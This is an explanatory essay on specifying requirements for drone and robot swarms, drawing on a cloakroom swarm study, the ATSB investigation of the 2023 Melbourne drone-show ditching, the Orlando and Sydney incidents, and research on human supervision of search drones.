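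*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit et al., 2026) takes its target from aviation safety practice, where failures classed as "hazardous" must occur less than once in ten million flight hours. To meet that target, a safety monitor on each drone, isolated from the less predictable swarm software, would need a score above 0.9991 in the paper's reliability model (presumably the share of faults it catches). This number is calculated rather than measured in flight, but a critic can at least see how it follows from the aviation target.

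One expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the cloakroom's requirements. The team also simulated all of them except the one about location devices, which the rules about people depend on. They used Gazebo, a 3D robot simulator, with a replica of a laboratory 4 metres square, but the paper reports no figures from these simulations. The room is also small for testing rules about distance, because a guest standing in the middle is within 3 metres of every point on the floor, so every robot would have to move very slowly.

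The paper calls both checks validation, but the simulation was closer to early verification. Validating the limits would require both the people who run cloakrooms and the people responsible for fire safety there, and one reviewer can't represent both groups.

The limits also omit how often the swarm may break them, which a usable requirement would specify. Suppose a swarm averages five approaches to people per 1,000 seconds, half the permitted number, and the approaches occur independently. About 3% of such periods will contain ten or more by chance, so over a five-hour event the swarm has roughly a 44% chance of breaking the limit at least once. This omission is common. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025), only 2 of the 116 requirements in the dataset were probabilistic, although the experts consulted said requirements are rarely completely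 deterministic in practice.

### Blocking the fire exit, in four versions

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues tested part of this specification. They call their approach corroborative because it compares evidence from a formal model, a simple simulator, a detailed simulator and real robots. An IEEE conference published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in May 2025.

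Five robots worked in an arena 3.7 metres square with three carriers, the platforms that hold the jackets. Each robot wandered at random until it found a carrier, then drove underneath, lifted it and wandered again until it reached a deposit area along one wall. The fire exit was in the opposite corner, behind a red zone of 85 by 185 cm surrounded by an amber buffer 50 cm wide.

The study focused on two requirements. The first is that no robot may ever enter the red zone and no more than one may be in the amber zone at a time. The second, as in AERoS, is that fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site. The first requirement limits where robots can be, which the percentage alone does not.

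The team ran 1,000 trials in the simple simulator, 10 in the detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They used the simulation data to build models for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and wrote about 55 properties to check. These models represent only how many robots are searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding an obstacle, so the team added labels from the simulation data to mark when a robot was in a forbidden zone.

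The swarm broke the fire-exit requirement at every level of testing. In the model built from the simple simulator, a robot entered the red zone at step 11, probably about 11 seconds into the run. In the detailed simulator, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds out of 200, and more than one was in the amber zone for 11 seconds. With real robots, those times rose to 73 and 44 seconds. The model checks on the simple simulator's data also showed some probability that the swarm would break the limit on stationary robots. That limit is extremely strict for five robots, because a single stopped robot is 20% of the swarm. The physical trials tested only the fire-exit requirement.

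The study presents these as emergent behaviours that nobody could have predicted from the robots' controllers alone. That seems doubtful for the red zone. The robots had no way to recognise it, since the tape on the floor was only there for human observers. The zone covers about 11% of the arena, so five robots placed at random would have at least one inside it about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. The real swarm had a robot inside it for 73 seconds, which looks much like aimless wandering. Nothing in S referred to the exit, so S could not keep the robots away from it. The study proposes putting a Bluetooth beacon at the door, which adds a fact to W, and a rule to avoid the beacon, which adds a line to S.

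Agreement between the four levels is weaker evidence than it appears, because the levels are not fully independent. The formal models contain averaged simulation data, so a violation in the simulator tends to reappear in the model. In the alpha studies, by contrast, researchers built the model from the robot's rule and could find failures that no simulation had produced. The detailed simulator and the real robots also ran the same control code. The physical trials are the most independent check, but there were only five.

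The zone timings also need caution. The study's definition counts a robot in the red zone as also being in the amber zone, but the detailed simulator's amber figures add up to 42 seconds, less than the 46 seconds in red. In the physical trials, the tracking cameras could lose a robot while it was underneath a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds. The team analysed positions once per second, but a robot at its top speed of 2 metres per second can cross the amber buffer in a quarter of a second. The swarm still failed, because it spent over a third of its time breaking the rule, but these problems would matter a good deal if a later version appeared to pass.

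### The missing drop-off

The first version of the simple simulator had no state for dropping off a carrier. A robot that had picked one up went back to searching within a single step of the program. The verification engineers noticed this, and the designers added the missing state.

The omission limits what anyone can check. The AERoS definition of a delivered box, with four feet in the zone and no robot touching it, describes the end of a drop-off. If dropping off takes no time and cannot fail, a simulation can't show a robot getting stuck halfway through or leaving a box across the edge of the zone. A property about robots in the drop-off state would have had nothing to refer to. Writing the properties exposed this gap in the model before any check had produced a result. The team now plans to have designers and verification engineers review the list of states together before anyone builds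 a simulation.

Even after the repair, the simple simulator removed carriers on delivery. The detailed one left them on the floor, so only it could show the deposit area filling up.

The simple simulator did expose a different problem. Robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than searching or carrying. In the extreme form of this, which engineers call livelock, the robots keep moving but get nothing done. Such a swarm could pass the rule against stationary robots even though guests were not getting their coats. The team plans to limit avoidance with random timeouts.

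### From jackets to wildfires

The AERoS paper named fire monitoring in natural environments as a case to try next, along with a worked example of the whole process. No published study seems to have taken a fire swarm through all six stages yet. The nearest is an ethical risk assessment by Winfield and colleagues, who cite AERoS as a way to build confidence in emergent behaviour. They imagine 30 large aircraft looking for fires over California around the clock for three months. AERoS's staffing ratio would give that swarm between two and six supervisors. The assessment rates risks as high, medium or low and sets no numerical limits. One risk it rates as high is that the swarm puts out fires people lit on purpose, such as controlled burns and barbecues. A cloakroom has no equivalent risk, so requirements carried over from the cloakroom swarm would not cover it.

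Real aircraft have flown on a smaller scale. The University of Bristol's *University researchers help develop AI-powered drones to prevent wildfires* describes a project involving Lancashire Fire and Rescue, the aircraft maker Windracers and Sabine Hauert, a co-author of AERoS. According to The Engineer's *Lancashire Fire and Rescue test Windracers drones for wildfire prevention*, one large drone and three small ones found and approached several small, controlled fires during a week of trials in Cornwall. The team hopes for swarms of up to 30, but none had been used on a wildfire when the BBC's *Drone swarms could stop wildfires, researchers say* appeared. A safe week with four aircraft is limited evidence about thirty, because the number of pairs that could collide rises from 6 to 435.

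Tests before deployment may never establish how the swarm will behave. In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (2026), Imrie, who researches safety assurance there, says that no existing method can predict which behaviour will emerge from a self-organising system. Some techniques can roughly measure how much emergence occurs, and he is interested in running them on deployed systems so that engineers could investigate when the measurement changes.

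## The loss of 427 drones over Melbourne

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 427 of 500 drones ended up in Victoria Harbour, Melbourne, within minutes of taking off for a light show. The drones were a centrally programmed fleet, although the investigators call them a swarm. Each drone flew its own list of timed waypoints and had no sensors for avoiding the others. A light show isn't an emergency, but few accidents with groups of drones have left such a complete record. The pilot had set the control computer to record its screen and microphone, and cameras around the harbour filmed the flight. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for two years, and its *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, published in July 2025, reconstructs the accident almost second by second.

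### From the last wind reading to the last drone

The drones' manufacturer, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 metres per second (15.6 knots). The crew's handheld meter read 14 knots on the ground at 17:50, 11 at 17:52, 12 at 17:54 and 14 at 18:17. Nobody took another reading in the 13 minutes before launch.

While preparing for launch, the pilot also had to move the show because a boat's mast stood in the fleet's path. The pilot had never done this before, so a colleague gave instructions by phone from 18:07. The pre-flight checklist was interrupted several times and took until 18:29. The port had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes from 18:30, so the ten-minute show had to start promptly or be cancelled. When the pilot questioned the wind at show height, the copilot, who was also the company's chief remote pilot, replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock.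 The last item on the checklist was the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified", perhaps as a joke, then launched the show a minute later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, which starts a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | Fifteen seconds after the first take-off, 45 drones show errors for being out of position |
| Next 30 seconds | Another 78 drones show the same kind of error |
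| 18:31:11 | The fleet automatically starts to move out over the water |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the fleet to loiter (hold position), but the command fails because no drones are selected |
| 18:31:48 | A second loiter command reaches every connected drone, and the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| About 18:40 | The last working drone returns |

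As the fleet moved out, the wind around it rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the drones faced more than five times the force at their wind limit. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the layers below. The others leaned into the wind at full throttle, some by as much as 53°, which left only about 60% of their thrust to hold them up. Damoda concluded from the flight logs that the motors could no longer provide enough lift, so the drones slowly sank while trying to loiter. The ATSB also attributes many of the descents to automatic failsafes, but Damoda's explanation fits the screen recording better, because most drones still showed as loitering when contact was lost. Divers recovered 236 of the lost drones.

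### What the investigators found

The ATSB named seven contributing factors. The pilot launched with the wind close to the limit, knowing that conditions were likely to be worse higher up. The crew didn't test the wind with one drone first. The wind then exceeded the limit above the launch site and reached more than twice that limit over the water. Neither crew member knew that the control software displayed the wind speed. A heavy workload weakened the pilot's assessment of the wind, and pressure to go ahead probably contributed to the launch.

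Four other factors increased the risk but, in the ATSB's view, did not contribute to the accident. The show was too high for the space kept clear around it, the software had no wind alert, the pilots had no formal training on its latest version, and the operator hadn't added the test flight to its procedures.

The ATSB made no finding about how many drones may be out of position before a show must stop, or about failsafes that suit one drone but not a fleet. Those questions come from applying the relation $W, S_1, \ldots, S_N \vdash R$ to the ATSB's evidence, as does the idea that the wind limit and the pilot's knowledge belonged to $W$.

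### A wind limit that the software did not check

To monitor an environment assumption while a system is running, engineers need a measurement, a threshold and a planned response when the measurement crosses it. Here the assumption was that the wind would stay below 8 metres per second at every drone throughout the flight. The handheld readings covered only one spot on the ground, before take-off. By a common rule of thumb, wind speed over open ground is proportional to the seventh root of height. A reading of 14 knots (7.2 metres per second) at head height would then mean about 13 metres per second at 126 metres, the top of the show. The wind there would stay within the limit only if the ground reading was below about 4.4 metres per second. Wind among harbourside towers is less regular, but a ground reading just under the drones' limit was still not good evidence that they could fly.

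The crew also had more than one wind limit to work from. The operator's wind plan of May 2023 set the limit at 14 knots, and a revision in June raised it to 15.3, less than 2% below the manufacturer's limit. On the recording, the pilot put the drones' threshold at 24 to 25 km/h, or about 13 knots. The final reading of 14 knots was therefore acceptable under the current plan, at the limit under the old one, and too high by the pilot's figure. The ATSB also seems to have confused units. Its table lists a gust of 29 knots at 17:54, but in its summary of the recording the pilot mentions gusts of 29 km/h, which is about half as fast and almost exactly the manufacturer's limit.

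Once in the air, the drones themselves provided much better wind measurements. The software estimated the wind from their tilt, motor speed and drift, and displayed the highest value in the top right corner of the screen. This value reached 8 metres per second ten seconds after the launch command and 9.9 metres per second after twenty seconds. The threshold was in the drones' documentation, but the software did not compare the measurements with it. An automatic comparison could have warned the pilot about 36 seconds before the fleet left the launch site.

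The ATSB did not count the missing alert as a cause because it couldn't determine whether an alert would have worked on a pilot who didn't know about the wind display. This seems too cautious, because the same software already used pop-up warnings that the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else. A pop-up about the wind would have needed no prior knowledge of the display, though a number that only turned red might well have gone unnoticed.

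The operator also relied on the wind limit to keep stray drones away from the public. It calculated its exclusion zone by assuming that a drone might fly off at full speed with a tailwind at the limit. For a show 122 metres high, this gave a distance of 70 metres. The pilot left only 47 to 54 metres between the geofence (the virtual boundary around the show) and a public jetty. The ATSB calculated that, with a wind of twice the limit, the distance should have been more than 100 metres. Wind above the limit made the drones more likely to stray and the exclusion zone too small to contain them.

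### A quarter of the fleet out of position

The software sorted each drone's errors by urgency. Red errors required the pilot to act, orange errors made the drone return by itself, and blue errors were for information. A drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position got a blue error, and the pilot was supposed to intervene only if it kept drifting further. That is reasonable for a single drone, which may recover when a gust passes. But no rule covered the total number of drones out of position, so the same rule still applied to each drone when 123 of them, about a quarter of the fleet, were out of position.

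Counting errors across the fleet can reveal a problem that no single error does. If each drone were out of position 1% of the time, independently of the others, a fleet of 500 would average five such errors, and 45 at once would practically never happen. So 45 errors suggest a shared cause, such as wind or faulty positioning. A fleet-wide rule might stop the show from leaving the launch site if more than 5% of the drones, or 25 of 500, are out of position. The fleet passed that number about half a minute before it moved out. The 5% is only an illustration, and an operator would need data from successful shows to choose a threshold that wouldn't keep stopping them. The software could already display warnings about several drones at once, but only used them for problems such as failed uploads and undelivered commands.

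The error was also based on each drone's distance from its planned position, but collisions depend on the distance between drones. The drones were 0.36 metres across and came within about 1.5 metres of each other during the show. If that distance is between their centres, two neighbours could each drift 0.57 metres towards the other and touch without either showing an error. A steady wind pushing the whole formation two metres sideways would put all 500 drones in error without bringing any of them closer together.

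### Failsafes designed for one aircraft

The pilot had several emergency commands, but each of them was much less useful for a whole fleet than for one drone.

| Command | Effect on one drone | Effect on the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | It holds its position | It works only if the wind lets the drones hold their positions |
| Return to launch | It flies back to the launch site | Collisions are likely because the drones can't avoid each other |
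| Land | It descends where it is | Over the harbour, every drone is lost |
| Shut off motors | It falls | Hundreds of drones fall, which is safe only if nobody is below |

The ATSB notes that return to launch was preferred only for single drones or small groups, because using it for the whole fleet would probably cause multiple collisions. The operator's manual still listed it as one way to bring down the whole fleet in other emergencies, such as a fire on the ground. Any drone that crossed the geofence also turned back automatically, and its motors shut off if it stayed outside. At least 11 drones crossed it. A strong enough gust could push a hundred across together and trigger a mass return that no pilot would choose to command.

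The procedure for autopilot failures had the same weakness. The pilot was supposed to send the affected drone home and, if that failed, fly it back with a hand controller. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time, but on this flight there were up to ten. One person with one controller can't guide ten drones home along different paths at once.

An earlier wind alert would therefore have helped only if the pilot had a safe way to respond. The best option was probably to land while the drones were still hovering over the launch site, though in that wind some might have collided or missed the site. A return designed for the fleet could bring down its ten layers one at a time, which would take ten minutes at one minute per layer. The batteries were designed for 16 to 18 minutes of a show, so they would have enough power for this near the start of a ten-minute show but not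 at the end. The waiting layers would also have to hold their positions, which these drones could not do.

### A display that the pilot did not know about

The wind display came with version 3 of the control software, which the operator received in April 2023. The pilots made familiarisation flights, but nobody checked what each of them had learned. The operator's regular proficiency checks depended on the date and aircraft type, so a new software version didn't trigger one. This pilot's next check wasn't due until October 2024. At least one other pilot at the company did know about the display.

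Damoda held that the crew should have been watching the screen. In van Lamsweerde's terms this is an expectation, but the operator's procedures didn't make it likely to be met. After launch, the copilot had to watch the sky and the drones, which left only the pilot to watch the screen. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the wind reach the limit. This is plausible, but the pilot said it in hindsight and had launched despite doubts about the wind higher up.

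The test flight depended on a similar expectation. The June revision of the wind plan allowed the crew to send up a "weather drone", but the crew worked from checklists that didn't mention it. Both said they hadn't known that the wind plan was attached to the event plan. The show-day checklist did require the pilot to measure the wind every five minutes in the last half hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity". The pilot was therefore most likely to stop measuring when overloaded, which is also when a rushed decision was most likely.

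### Which changes have been made

The operator now requires two pilots approved by the aviation regulator at every show, restricts interruptions before launch, and has several points in the launch sequence where the crew can stop. It also checks the wind at show height beforehand, and the ATSB's *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone* lists that issue as adequately addressed.

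The ATSB made two recommendations. One asked Damoda to add a wind alert. The ATSB's entry on the issue (2025, since updated) records that Damoda released a three-stage alert on 20 April 2026, with pop-ups that the pilot must acknowledge. The ATSB closed the issue three days later on the basis of Damoda's description. The other asked the operator for a process to ensure all pilots understand software changes before they fly. The operator had written a guide to the current features, but the ATSB (2025) wanted a process that would also cover future ones, and still listed the issue as open in May 2026.

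The pop-ups deal with the wind display well because the pilot doesn't have to know where to look. Neither recommendation covers a limit on the number of drones out of position or a safe return for the whole fleet. The new stopping points could make those two safeguards less important for light shows, which can be cancelled. A team searching for survivors after a storm would need them more, because it may have to fly close to the wind limit.

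### Sydney and Orlando

On 25 May 2026, 89 of 1,000 drones came down during a show at Cockle Bay in Sydney Harbour. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation. It was still collecting evidence at the end of May and was due to finish in the last quarter of the year. The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency that made the drones' positions less accurate. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes the company's statement that the affected drones began failsafe landings while the pilots stopped the rest in the air, and that the rest then returned home. If this account is accurate, stopping and returning worked for a large fleet when the remaining drones could still hold their positions.

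The failsafe landings are more worrying. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that six drones landed on boardwalks and a bridge. Skymagic says that no drone left the show's safety boundary. Both can be true if the boundary included the boardwalks and the bridge, but then the landings were safe only if people stayed off them.

The Orlando accident of 21 December 2024 happened in clear weather, with a wind of only 6 knots. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found early on that nobody had sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how the crew had restarted all 500 drones, removed two that weren't ready and seen the rest show green. The green lights showed that each drone was ready, but not that the fleet had the right plan. The drones rose unevenly and collided,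 and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the NTSB found the show was 59 feet (18 metres) out of place, closer to the spectators, and that the pilot hadn't updated the geofence. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) adds that somebody had entered the wrong centre point in the software. Checking a programmed fleet's flight paths before take-off helps only if those paths are loaded onto the drones and correctly positioned.

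The Orlando pilot lost control of 43 drones and let the others finish the show. Pausing them and bringing them back would have taken several steps and might have created new hazards, so letting them continue may have been the safest choice. The remaining drones landed without further incident. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, later suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show. The show's operator, Sky Elements, now requires two certified pilots, as the Melbourne operator does, along with an independent check of show settings and larger safety zones. Neither company's list of changes includes a tested way to bring back the rest of a fleet after some drones have started to fall.

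## Search drones supervised by a few people

DroneResponse is a system for flying several semi-autonomous drones in an emergency. Jane Cleland-Huang, Ankit Agrawal and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame developed it with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. The Melbourne crew launched a fleet that followed fixed paths. In a river search, however, the next step depends on what a drone has just seen. The specification therefore has to state which decisions the drones may make alone and which need a person.

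### One river search

Agrawal and colleagues describe the steps of a successful search. The drones fly their patterns until one drone's vision model detects a person with enough confidence. That drone raises an alert and tracks the person it may have found. A drone commander checks the images and confirms the sighting, then notifies the incident commander, who confirms it again and sends the rescue boat. The drone commander checks that the tracking drone has enough battery and recalls the others.

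| Decision | What the drones do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Fly their patterns, going lower or slower over likely spots | Mark the area and point out places where the current traps people |
| Whether it is a person | Detect, and track at once if permitted | Confirm, reject or ask for images from other angles |
| Whether two drones have found the same person | Compare images and estimated positions | Settle doubtful cases and choose which drone tracks |
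| Whether to deliver a float | Compare the delivery time with the boat's expected arrival | Correct the arrival time and judge whether the person could use a float |
| What to do when a battery runs low | Warn, look for a replacement, then fly home | Choose the replacement or forbid the return |

People can intervene by adding information, giving a command or changing a drone's permissions. When people add information, the drones still decide what to do. In a second scenario, firefighters report smoke at one end of a building and the drones revise their survey plan. A command determines a single decision, but changing permissions also affects later ones. A commander might withdraw a drone's permission to track without approval because the weather is unlike anything in the vision model's training data.

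A drone can also change its own permissions. Discussions with the US Navy led to a rule for sailors overboard. If a drone has found someone and no other drone or rescue crew is near, it switches off its return-home function. It stays until its battery runs out, then lands in the water and serves as a beacon. A person can switch the function back on.

The river scenario assumes exactly one victim in the search area, so recalling the other drones after the first confirmed sighting is reasonable. But if two people have fallen in, the recall ends the search for the second. The scenario is only partial, and a full specification would presumably have a branch for this.

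### What the supervisor sees, and what happens if nobody answers

For the supervisor's side, Agrawal and colleagues use situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding why, and projecting what will happen next. The display tracks each drone's location and state. An early mock-up also listed battery, health, altitude and equipment. When a person asks a drone to explain a decision, it must report the decision, the information it had at the time and the reason.

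An explanation on request helps only a supervisor who already suspects something. The Melbourne pilot never looked at the wind display because they didn't know it existed, and a drone commander who didn't doubt a drone would have no reason to question it. The paper says designers should identify the situations in which drones must give an explanation, so a team could require one, unprompted, from any drone that leaves its search pattern, for example.

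The paper gives no time limit for the supervisor's answer and no default action if no answer comes. This matters most for a drone with little autonomy, which needs permission before it starts tracking. Suppose such a drone hovers directly above someone in water moving at 1.5 metres per second, and its camera covers 34 metres along the river. The person will drift out of view in about 11 seconds. These numbers are only illustrative, but a deadline should be based on the river's speed, the camera's coverage and the requirement that nobody is lost once found.

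The right default when a supervisor doesn't respond depends on which mistake is worse. A drone that tracks a floating log for a minute is lost to the search only for that minute, but if it loses a real person while waiting for an answer, the search may not find them again. The drone should therefore treat silence as permission to track. It should still need approval to recall the other drones, because otherwise an unanswered false sighting would end the whole search.

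Agrawal and colleagues offer 17 questions for eliciting requirements from emergency staff. The questions cover what triggers a command, how a drone should respond to it, and when a person might override a drone's decision, but none directly addresses how long the drone should wait for a person. Their formal model has a related gap. It represents roles, decisions, permissions and interactions, but they deliberately left out individual people and drones because the model doesn't depend on which drone holds which role. However, it does matter whether three requests go to three people or to one. A single supervisor may be unable to answer all three even if each is easy, which is again a group-level problem that no single interaction reveals.

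Timing also affects overrides. In the paper's example, a tracking drone runs low on power and the others start choosing a replacement. The commander assigns a drone directly, which cancels the choice in progress. The example doesn't cover a command that arrives just after the drones have chosen. In that case, two drones might follow the same person while their own stretches of river go unsearched.

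### Designing with firefighters, and looking for hazards

The team worked with emergency staff through brainstorming, interviews, participatory design sessions and early field tests. The firefighters' experience changed what the drones were for. In spring 2019 sessions, they asked for heat maps of roofs, because roofs weakened by hidden fires had collapsed without warning and injured many firefighters. They also suggested that drones could mark hot spots with lasers.

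A separate design study, *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, 2020), focused on situational awareness. The researchers gave the emergency experts cards describing six well-known ways a design can damage awareness, plus three the researchers had added for this kind of work. The cards let rescue experts criticise an interface in its designers' terms. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) notes that this earlier work mostly dealt with the information drones send to people. The project then turned to communication in both directions.

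Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues studied the safety of the same system in *Hazard analysis for human-on-the-loop interactions in sUAS systems* (2021). They started from hazards to the aircraft and worked back to the points where a person interacts with it, recording what could go wrong at each point and how to reduce the risk. They compared the resulting hazard trees with recent drone incidents and asked six experts to use them. A hazard tree can only contain mistakes that somebody has imagined, so *HIFuzz* (2023) adds fuzz testing, in which software feeds a system many varied and unexpected inputs to see what breaks. The inputs represent human actions, and the aim is to find dangerous interactions before field tests.

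Adjustable autonomy creates a hazard of its own. Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which a system changed its level of autonomy to suit the operator's workload. Frequent changes reduced the operators' awareness because they had to keep working out afresh what the machines would do. Permissions that can change at any moment give the commander more control but also more to remember.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

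The best field evidence on supervising large groups comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested swarms in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They collected data on two commanders over twelve shifts in November 2021.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and assigned tasks such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. The ground and air vehicles all reported to a central dispatcher, so they were not strictly a swarm.

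Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. It treated a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, which is 3.1%. (The paper prints 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.)

The commander was overloaded more often in some periods than the average suggests. On 16 November, visitors were watching, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles and was overloaded in 16% of the estimates. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the share fell to 5%. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles during the shift, though they were not all active at once.

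Several conditions made this impressive finding possible. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Other staff watched for safety, changed batteries and sometimes told the commander which orders to give. The vehicles recognised targets by printed tags, which DARPA had chosen because software could read them easily. A commander in a river search would have to decide whether blurred shapes in the water were people, and OFFSET's commanders had no equivalent task.

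The team couldn't fit an eye tracker into the headset, so it used an average for visual workload, taken from a model of someone supervising a single simulated aircraft. That average doesn't rise when the commander is searching a crowded scene, so the study may have missed some overload. Stress probably inflated the estimates, because it raises heart rate, which the algorithm can count as physical effort. The noise meter also kept failing, and the team replaced the lost readings with random values drawn from a distribution that matched the good ones. The 3.1% figure is therefore rough, and it measures the commanders' workload, not how many targets their vehicles missed. Adams calls the work a first step and not a final solution in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

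### Why a fixed ratio is a poor specification

In the OFFSET records, workload did not always rise and fall with the number of vehicles. This makes it hard to turn such results into a rule, such as one supervisor for every 20 drones. The cloakroom specification set a similar rule, requiring each trained person to monitor between 5 and 20 robots.

The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and hardly anything was flying. About half an hour later, the same commander was directing more than 100 simulated vehicles with a mostly normal workload. Simulated vehicles are easier to command than real ones because they always carry out their orders and never block each other. Even so, the commander's hardest work came from malfunctioning equipment. Later in the shift, some older drones began falling from the sky in gusts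 of 28 miles per hour (12.5 metres per second). The commander couldn't recall them until the vehicles' position data returned, and began doing so about six minutes after the launch.

The type of vehicle also matters, but the evidence is mixed on whether drones or ground robots are harder to supervise. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier studies had found that workload rose with the number of ground robots, and noted that drones often meet fewer physical barriers. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people who monitored aerial vehicles had lower awareness and a higher workload than those who monitored ground vehicles. These findings could both hold if drones need rescuing from obstacles less often but are harder to follow when something goes wrong. A ratio of vehicles to people doesn't distinguish between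 these two kinds of work.

The most serious problem appears when a deadline is added. Suppose each of N drones asks for help once every T seconds on average, and each request takes the supervisor h seconds. The fraction of the supervisor's time that the requests take up is

$$\rho = \frac{N h}{T}$$

If one supervisor oversees 20 drones, each drone sends a request every ten minutes, and each request takes 20 seconds to handle, then ρ is 20 × 20 / 600, or 0.67. The supervisor is busy two-thirds of the time. If false sightings caused by sun on the water triple the number of requests, ρ rises to 2 and the supervisor falls further behind every minute, even though there is still one supervisor for 20 drones.

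Even on the good day, requests will sometimes arrive together and queue. If they arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random (the standard simple model uses an exponential distribution), the chance of waiting longer than t seconds before the supervisor even looks is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \rho\, e^{-(1-\rho)\,t/h}$$

By this calculation, 56% of possible sightings would miss the deadline with 20 drones and a ten-second limit, even though the supervisor is free a third of the time. To keep late answers below 5%, the same supervisor could handle only two drones.

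A better specification would state the required outcome and derive the number of drones from it. It might require that a person looks at 95% of possible sightings within ten seconds, and that a drone starts tracking by itself if nobody has looked by then. The expected rate of requests then belongs in W, as an assumption that software can monitor during the flight. If the queue grows, the system can bring in a second supervisor, group sightings of the same object or let drones track without sending a request. Because drones would track by default, a late answer would do much less harm, so one person could reasonably supervise more than two drones.

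### What aviation law allows

Section 107.35 of the US federal rules for small drones bars anyone from piloting more than one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Fire departments and other public bodies can instead seek their own FAA authorisation to fly as public aircraft operators, and the FAA has a faster procedure for emergencies.

The EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, doesn't apply to firefighting or search and rescue that public authorities carry out or commission. Member states set the rules for those flights. A private company with several drones would normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The UK rule for swarms has operators show the CAA how they will work out the minimum crew. This is closer to a usable requirement than a fixed crew size, because the crew can depend on the job.

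Legal limits also change, so a specification should record them with a date. Agrawal and colleagues cite the US ban on flying at night without a waiver as one rule that limits a drone's autonomy. The FAA removed that ban in 2021 for pilots who have the required training and fly aircraft with anti-collision lights. Software that still enforced the old rule would keep drones on the ground during a legal night search.

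### Supervisors who are sure they can see the fault

Supervision also depends on people noticing when something is wrong. *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020) tested this with 50 online volunteers, who watched videos of six simulated drones. One drone had a damaged motor that slowed it and pushed it sideways. The drones normally matched their neighbours' average velocity, so the damaged one pulled the whole group off course. In one scenario the group flew from one inspection to the next, and in the other it turned away from a car park to inspect a car accident.

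Pang and Liu's method, Trust-R, gives each drone a trust level and reduces its influence on its neighbours when that level is low. With the ordinary method, the group finished 20.6 metres from its target in the first scenario and 9.8 metres in the second. With Trust-R, it finished within 2.0 and 3.2 metres. The volunteers' average trust rose from 1.94 to 3.83 out of 5 in the first scenario, and from 2.18 to 4.08 in the second.

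The higher ratings mainly confirm that people trust drones more when they fly where they should. The volunteers' failure to spot the fault is more useful for a specification. In the first scenario, 51% identified the part of the group that contained the damaged drone, and 11% identified the drone itself. Yet on average they rated the ease of finding the fault at 3.75 out of 5, close to "easy". Such mistakes also matter for Trust-R because it takes its trust levels from human ratings. If a supervisor blames a healthy drone, its neighbours will start to ignore it and may give more weight to the damaged one.

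The volunteers only watched, so the study can't show whether trust leads to better decisions in an emergency. "The operator trusts the swarm" would be a bad requirement anyway, because an operator can trust a faulty swarm. Testers could instead damage one drone and require the supervisor to identify it, or the software to flag it, within a stated time.

### People who work among the robots

A firefighter inside a building has a different relationship with robots from a commander at a screen. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had to rely on robots they had just encountered. The 22 participants were 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each searched a mock fire scene of about 200 square metres for damaged gas pipes with two small rovers, which two experimenters secretly drove. Participants could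 check some pipes alone but had to call a rover to help with others.

For half of the participants, the rovers stopped responding for three minutes. The screen showed a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a rover saw a message that it was unavailable. These participants trusted the rovers less afterwards than the other group did. They sent the rovers about 35 messages, compared with 12 in the other group, and took more than two minutes longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many joint tasks they completed, apparently because the participants who lost contact went back to finish those tasks once it returned.

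People interpreted the same short message differently. Some thought the rovers had a signal fault, others thought they were doing something more important, and some called them selfish or rude. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." A specification can require the screen to show the cause, the rover's current task and a time after which the person should carry on alone, but it can't guarantee radio contact, which is part of W. Most participants said a proper explanation could repair trust, though some who got their rovers back said they still trusted them less than before.

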